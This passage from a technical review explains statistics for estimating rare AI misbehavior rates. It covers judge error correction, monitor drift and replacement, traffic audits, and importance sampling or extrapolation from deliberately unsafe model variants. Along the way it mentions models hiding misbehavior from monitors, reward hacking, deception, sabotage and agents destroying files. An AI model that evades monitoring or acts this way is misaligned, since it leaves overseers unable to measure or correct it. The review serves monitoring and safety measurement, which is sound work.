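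Fiedler also proves that switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem if the labels still come from only one model. To be correct for another model, PPI++ would need a weight λ of 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen correction. In one set of simulations, he kept the difference in J between the two models at 0.05 and made the judge progressively worse. The intervals computed from shared error rates missed the true difference too often even for a moderately good judge, and missed it more often as J fell.

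#### A correction with the wrong sign

His most striking result comes from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% of the biology questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points:

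| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels from each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction greatly increased the raw error, and the true value fell well outside its interval. This was mostly because the judge's sensitivity differed between the models. It recognized 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and by the formula above, this mismatch alone lowers Gemma's corrected accuracy by nearly 50 points. Even PPI++ got only the sign right.

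Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. In biology the difference was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, so this check would have given clear warning. In mathematics the interval included zero, so the check would not have given clear warning, even though the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval −15.6 to −3.0) when the two models were practically tied.

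When misbehavior is rare, a developer should compare the false positive rate (f) and sensitivity (Se) separately instead of checking the difference in J, because a small change in J can hide a large error in the corrected rate. If f doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, J falls only from 0.799 to 0.798, but correcting with the old rates gives 145 per 100,000 instead of 20. If Se falls from 80% to 60%, J drops by 0.2, but the corrected rate falls only from 20 to 15.

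A developer who labels responses from several models has to estimate the monitor's error rates separately for each model. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) advises including several models' responses in the labelled set to capture biases specific to each, but pooling the labels averages those biases together. Suppose f is 80 per 100,000 on one model and 120 on another, and both misbehave at a rate of 20 per 100,000. The pooled f is 100, and the correction gives −5 for the first model and 45 for the second. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also found that safety judges' accuracy varied with the model that wrote the response, although its human labels cover only responses that another judge had flagged.

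#### When old error rates are good enough

Lee and colleagues' argument for reusing old error rates depends on the judge's error rate for each true label staying the same. This is most plausible from week to week within one deployment, when the monitor and model are the same and the traffic is similar, and least plausible across a model release, which Fiedler studied.

To keep the running example's corrected rate within a quarter of the truth, the error rate f has to stay within about 4% of its old value, but the error rate Se can change by 25%. Confirming that f has changed by less than 4% takes at least as much labelling as measuring it again, so reusing the old value saves no labelling. Reusing Se may save a great deal.

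This favors the simpler correction, flag rate × precision ÷ sensitivity, with precision measured again each period. If f rises by a fifth, the flag rate rises and precision falls from 13.8% to 11.8%, so the estimate stays at 20. The only remaining assumption is that sensitivity has not changed.

That assumption can still fail badly with a new model. Suppose the new model misbehaves twice as often as the old one but is less open about it, so the monitor catches 40% of cases instead of 80%. The monitor then raises 1,160 flags per million conversations, of which 160 are real, both the same as before. Reviewers would see no sign on the dashboard or in the flagged conversations that misbehavior had doubled. Detecting the change would require known cases of the new model's own misbehavior or an audit of the conversations the monitor passed.

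### Replacing a monitor without breaking the series

When a developer replaces its monitor, it can run the old and new versions side by side for a while. Suppose they read the same million conversations, and both flag 1,100 of them. The new monitor also flags 260 that the old one passed, and the old one flags 60 that the new one passed. Reviewers need to read only the 320 conversations on which the monitors disagree:

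| | Conversations | Real cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged only by the new monitor | 260 | 10 | 250 |
| Flagged only by the old monitor | 60 | 4 | 56 |

The new monitor therefore catches 6 more cases and raises 194 more false alarms. If reviewers had already confirmed 160 cases among the old monitor's flags, the new one catches 166, or 1.04 times as many. Dividing later counts of confirmed cases by 1.04 makes them comparable with the old series, even if the developer doesn't know how many cases both monitors miss. The factor applies to the model and traffic on which the developer measured it, so it's best not to replace the monitor and the monitored model on the same day.

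*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows what can happen without such a link. Twelve language models graded 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays an average of 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen scores fall steeply even if its students wrote as well as before. Calibrating each version on 100 human-graded essays removed the false decline to within about 13 points in most cases. Re-grading the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the study's five version changes with high probability, while detecting the smallest, a change of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

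Side-by-side runs are possible only while the old version is available. In Sunkavalli's study, the provider closed access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and the English essays. A developer that depends on another company's model should compare the two versions as soon as a successor appears. An open-weight model that the developer stores itself can serve as a fixed second monitor for years, even if it is less accurate than the main one.

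### Models in which the error rates drift

Instead of treating error rates as either fixed or new, a Bayesian model can let them change gradually. It extends the hierarchical model that Gelman and Carpenter used for antibody tests, with successive weeks in place of separate studies. A common choice is a random walk on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of f this week = log-odds of f last week + a random step

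Sensitivity and the true rate each have their own steps. The estimate uses labels from every week but gives less weight to older ones, because f may have changed since then.

The larger the steps in f, the sooner labels go out of date. Suppose the developer has just measured f with a standard error of 5%, and f typically moves by 3% a week. After four weeks, the uncertainty in f has grown to √(5² + 4 × 3²), or 7.8%. In the running example, the correction multiplies relative errors in f by 6.3, so the uncertainty in the true rate grows from 31% to 49%.

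In weeks without new labels, the statistical model can't determine why the flag rate moved. Suppose the flag rate jumps from 116 to 136 per 100,000, and the developer has assumed typical weekly steps of 5 per 100,000 for the true rate and 3 per 100,000 for f. The model divides the jump in proportion to the variances these steps produce in the flag rate, which are about 16 and 9. It therefore attributes 64% of the jump to misbehavior and estimates a true rate of about 36. If the developer had assumed steps of 3 for the true rate and 5 for f, the same data would have given an estimate of about 25. The model is useful for combining weekly labels and showing how much uncertainty has built up since the last ones, but it doesn't replace new labels.

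### When to label again

Most of the changes that matter are the developer's own decisions, so it knows about them in advance and can prepare for each:

| Event | What to do before publishing the next rate |
|---|---|
| New monitor version or prompt | Run both versions on the same traffic and label the disagreements |
| New monitored model | Label its flags separately and test sensitivity on its own misbehavior |
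| New policy | Relabel an earlier sample under the new definition and restate the old rate |
| Alarm about changed traffic | Recalculate f from the new mix and label flags from the topics that grew |
| No known event | Read about 200 flags a month and replay a stored sample of traffic |

Policy changes are easy to neglect. If a developer decides that translating hateful text is acceptable, cases that counted as misbehavior last month become false alarms this month, although neither the model nor the monitor has changed. Refreshing its gold sets can show Pinterest this kind of change only if people relabel the old items under the new rules.

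Zhang and Yang suggest a quick test of about 200 calls before using a new judge. If more than half of its scores are the same, or it barely separates good items from flawed ones, the developer shouldn't use it. If its rankings differ from the old judge's by more than either judge's rankings vary between runs, the developer should re-score the old items or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, recalibration may be enough. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, recalibrating on the anchors cut disagreements about which proposals passed from 33% to 19%. A test this small would detect a broken monitor, but not a change of 0.02 percentage points in f.

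Regular checks also need to be large enough to detect the smallest change the developer cares about. If reviewers check 200 flags a month, they would almost certainly notice precision doubling from 14% to 28%, but they would usually miss a rise from 14% to 17%. Detecting the smaller rise reliably would take about 2,200 flags in each month, which is more than the running example's monitor raises in a million conversations.

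## How can rates too low to observe be estimated?

Every method so far needs some real cases to count. A behavior that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear among the roughly 700,000 conversations in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 study. But if people held a billion conversations a day with the model, the behavior would occur about 100 times a day. A developer can work out how common such a behavior could be and still be absent from a sample, or try to calculate its probability from the model itself.

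### What a traffic sample can rule out

If a developer finds no case of a particular behavior in 700,000 conversations, the rule of three puts its rate below about 0.4 per 100,000. This works only for a behavior the developer knew to look for. Williams and colleagues also wanted to rule out kinds of misbehavior that nobody had listed, so they preregistered a threshold above which their audit should not miss one.

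They assume that the audit finds every new type that occurs at least 10 times in the sample, and that there are at most 10 new types. They accept a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each type. The threshold is the lowest rate at which

P(fewer than 10 occurrences in N conversations) ≤ 0.05/10

For rare events, this probability depends almost entirely on the expected number of occurrences. If that number is 20, fewer than 10 turn up about 0.5% of the time. The threshold is therefore

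20/N = 20/700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000

Most of the increase from 0.4 comes from requiring ten occurrences. If the researchers had allowed for only one new type, the threshold would still be 2.2 per 100,000.

The audit found no new type of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's production traffic. If the assumptions hold, a new type could still occur almost 29,000 times in a billion conversations without reaching the threshold.

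The weakest assumption is that the audit catches every behavior that occurs ten times. If it has only a 50% chance of recognizing each occurrence and still needs to recognize ten, the expected number of occurrences has to be 40 instead of 20, and the threshold doubles to 5.7 per 100,000. If it recognizes one occurrence in ten, the threshold is 29 per 100,000.

An audit may also miss a whole type of misbehavior, such as a kind of deception that the auditing model doesn't recognize as deception. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the audit would miss 4,000 occurrences as easily as 40. In the one test Williams and colleagues have of this, their audit would have found calculator hacking, the only significant new type they know of in this period, before GPT-5.1's release. They call the evidence limited, and one success in one attempt is compatible with an audit that finds only 5% of new types.

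Even with a perfect audit, lowering the threshold to one in 10 million would take 200 million conversations.

### Rare prompts and rare replies

A misbehavior can be rare because few prompts can provoke it, or because the prompts that can provoke it seldom do. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton started this line of research in 2024 by studying the first case. They used small language models that always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), and estimated how often a random prompt would make a model choose a particular token.

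Parulekar and Liu (2026) reuse this benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The benchmark covers probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton had established the correct probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random prompts for each type of text.

One of Wu and Hilton's approaches searches for prompts that trigger the token and weights each by how likely it was to occur. Parulekar and Liu found that for the rarest tokens this search often finds no such prompt and returns an estimate of zero. The other approach extrapolates from the model's internal activations and tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

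Parulekar and Liu's own method divides the path to the event into stages and multiplies the chances of getting from each stage to the next. For example, six stages with a one-in-ten chance each give an overall chance of one in a million. The method's estimates were less biased than the extrapolation's but varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor worried about catastrophes may prefer the method that overestimates. An estimate of zero is the more dangerous error because the auditor can't tell whether the model is safe or the search failed.

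### Sampling from a less safe model

Most later work keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model's reply would be harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model generated 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

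Most of the 74% is real, rather than the result of false alarms, if the judge was about as accurate on Llama's replies as on those of another model, Olmo-3-7B. Olmo got a flag on only 17.9% of requests, which limits evenly spread false alarms to about 2 per 100,000 replies. If the judge had wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would have received at least one flag even if the model always refused.

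Writing 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw replies from an unsafe version of the model and weight each one by how much less likely the real model was to write it:

estimate = average of label × (probability under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe one)

The label is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so anyone with access to both models can compute it.

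Suppose the real model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version does so once in ten. Of 1,000 replies from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful, with an average weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is 100 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. If all the harmful replies had the same weight, the standard error would be about 10% of the estimate. Sampling the real model directly would take about a million replies to reach the same precision.

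Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by finding the average difference between the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and partly removing it while the model writes. They keep this version close to the original by mixing in the original's token probabilities and letting the original finish each reply. They choose the settings by searching on a tenth of the requests.

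The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and about 500 were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. That saving is far smaller than the thousandfold saving in the ideal example, where the weights were equal. The comparison also can't test estimates of much rarer events, because the reference values came from 10,000 direct samples. One published estimate is 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm.

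#### When the unsafe version fails differently

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the original agent and the unsafe version misbehave in different ways. Suppose the original agent wrongly destroys files in 10 of every 100,000 runs, using a delete command in one and overwriting the files in the other nine. The unsafe version uses the delete command in 10% of runs but overwrites files in only one run in a million.

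A sample of 1,000 runs from the unsafe version will almost always contain no overwriting, and the estimate will be about 1 per 100,000 instead of the true 10. About one sample in a thousand will include a run with overwriting, which has a weight of 90 and raises the estimate to about 9,000 per 100,000. The average over all samples is correct, but almost every estimate is about a tenth of the true rate, and a researcher can't detect the error from the sample.

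Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). They train the unsafe version by changing the model's weights. When the importance weights become unstable, they limit how far that version moves from the original. Unlike the steering method, theirs doesn't need examples of the rare event.

They tested it on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as rare as one in a billion, in two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the simplest events, which depend on whether particular tokens appear, it used over 800 times less computing than direct sampling when probabilities were below one in 10 million. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for such rare events were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to tell one in 10 million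 from one in 10,000, but not to show that a new model is twice as safe as the old one.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not the unsafe version. They repeatedly shift sampling effort toward unfinished replies that look more likely to end in the rare event.

### Extrapolating from a model that fails more often

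A developer usually has an older version of its model from before the latest safety training. Instead of reweighting replies from one unsafe model, it can create a series of increasingly unsafe ones, count failures where they are common, and follow the trend back. For a choice between two tokens, the series is

log-odds = older model's log-odds + α × (older model's log-odds − safer model's log-odds)

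An α of −1 gives the safer model, 0 gives the older one, and positive values go further in the unsafe direction. If the odds of the bad token are one to 100,000 in the safer model and one to 10,000 in the older one, they are one to 1,000 at an α of 1 and one to 100 at an α of 2. On a logarithmic scale, these odds rise in an exactly straight line as α increases. The trend for whole replies is only roughly straight, and it bends once failures become common.

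Francisco Pernice and Santiago Aranguri introduced this method, logit-path extrapolation, in 2026. They mixed Qwen 3 4B with a version that no longer refuses requests, and fitted a line to the failure rates of several mixtures. The method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling to separate prompts that the model had answered at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it had never answered. This test shows how well the method ranks prompts, but not how accurate its estimated rates are. The result also depends on the judge's accuracy, since a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would put 63% of the never-answered prompts in the wrong group.

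*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) needs labels at only one point in the series. It calculates how quickly each failing reply becomes more probable as α rises, and averages this over the failures to get the slope of the line.

The main example is a coding model that should compare two secret tokens without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. In one batch of 1,024 replies at an α of 4.5, the model failed 124 times, which was enough to estimate both the failure rate at that α and the slope. For 37 of 41 test targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The method used about 1,000 labels to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000.

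An error in the line's slope matters more the further we extrapolate. Going from a failure rate of 10% down to one in 100,000 spans four powers of ten, so a 10% error in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5.

Reichherzer and colleagues also compared extrapolation with importance sampling. Importance sampling was more accurate for short expressions, where the model could fail in only one way. For longer functions, which could fail in several ways, extrapolation avoided the large errors that importance sampling made. Deception and sabotage take many forms, so they are probably more like the longer functions.

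### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across prompts instead of models. They first measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply to it shows the behavior. They convert each probability P into a score, ψ = −log(−log P), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

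log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = a·ψ + b

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The line predicts that the exponent shrinks by a third each time prompts become ten times rarer. One prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of at least one in 464, and one in 100,000 at least one in 60. On this line, roughly 90% of the misbehavior would come from prompts rarer than one in 1,000, so a test of 1,000 prompts would contain almost none of the prompts that cause most of it.

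The researchers tested the method on prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all settings, including forecasts from only 100 prompts, it was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

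### From a set of prompts to a deployment rate

An estimate for a fixed set of prompts is not yet a rate of misbehavior in deployment. For that, the developer also needs to know how common each kind of prompt is:

deployment rate = sum over kinds of prompt of (share of traffic × chance of a bad reply)

If one conversation in 1,000 contains a certain kind of harmful request and the model answers one in 10,000 of these requests, it misbehaves in one in 10 million conversations in deployment. If such requests are ten times as common as the developer assumed, the misbehavior is too, even if the developer estimated the model's response rate precisely.

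Small changes in wording can also change the estimated chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. If users used each of the 25 rewrites equally often, the average chance would be at least 0.76%, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

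They then used 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst risk in the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewrites at random, so most prompts in the larger group were probably new wordings of requests already in the smaller one. That is much easier than predicting what users will ask next year. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

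*SCARCE* (2026) estimates the chance of a safety violation per turn across all users, based on an explicitly assumed share of adversarial users. Readers can see how the estimate changes with that share, but someone still has to find out what the actual share is.

A developer with real conversations could avoid assuming the mix by applying importance sampling to a random selection of them. Sampling 500 replies for each of 10,000 conversations would require 5 million replies. This method would work if the behavior were a rare reply to many ordinary prompts. But if only one conversation in a million could provoke the behavior, the selection would have a 99% chance of containing no such conversation. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for such cases, but it helps only if the developer can tell which conversations are risky.

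### The judge sets a floor

Suppose a behavior occurs once in 10 million conversations, and the judge wrongly flags one clean conversation in 100,000. Ten million conversations would then contain one real case and about 100 false flags. With a sensitivity of 80%, the Rogan-Gladen correction would turn any relative error in the false-positive rate into a relative error 125 times as large in the estimated rate. To estimate the true rate to within 25%, the developer would have to know the false-positive rate to within 0.2%, which would take about 25 billion labelled clean conversations.

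People could read the 100 flags instead. But if they wrongly confirmed just one of them, the count would double.

Importance sampling doesn't remove this floor, because on average it estimates how often the judge would flag the real model's replies, including false alarms. It can also magnify a single mistake. In the earlier example, each harmful reply had a weight of about 1/1,000. If the unsafe version refuses half the time and the real model almost always refuses, each refusal has a weight of about 2, so one wrongly flagged refusal among 1,000 replies would raise the estimate from 10 to about 210 per 100,000.

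Stray false alarms affect extrapolation less, because it counts failures under conditions where failures are common. But if harmless replies that look like failures become more common along with the real ones, extrapolation estimates the combined rate of both. Confirming an estimate of one in 10 million in real traffic also still means dealing with the 100 false flags.

The studies differ in how much they rely on a fallible judge:

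| Source | What decides that the event occurred | Rarest events with a reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | A language model | About 1 in 10,000 replies |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | A fixed program, such as a code parser | About 1 in 100,000 replies |
| Jones and colleagues | Mostly the probability of one exact sentence or keyword | The riskiest of 90,000 prompts |
| Yang and colleagues | Events chosen so that their probability can be verified | 1 in a billion replies |
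| Parulekar and Liu | The model's most probable next token | 1 in a billion prompts |

Angell and colleagues list the judge's errors as a limitation and do not correct for them. They add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might produce harmful replies that the judge doesn't recognize. The other four largely avoid the problem by choosing events that a simple rule can identify, though such a rule can misidentify the behavior of interest. For example, in a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues counted any reply that contained a keyword such as "bleach", which would include a warning never to use it.

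The methods that estimate rates as low as one in a billion have therefore been tested on events far simpler than deception. For behavior that only a language model or a person can recognize, the lowest rate checked directly in these studies is about one in 10,000, which is five times the true rate in the running example.
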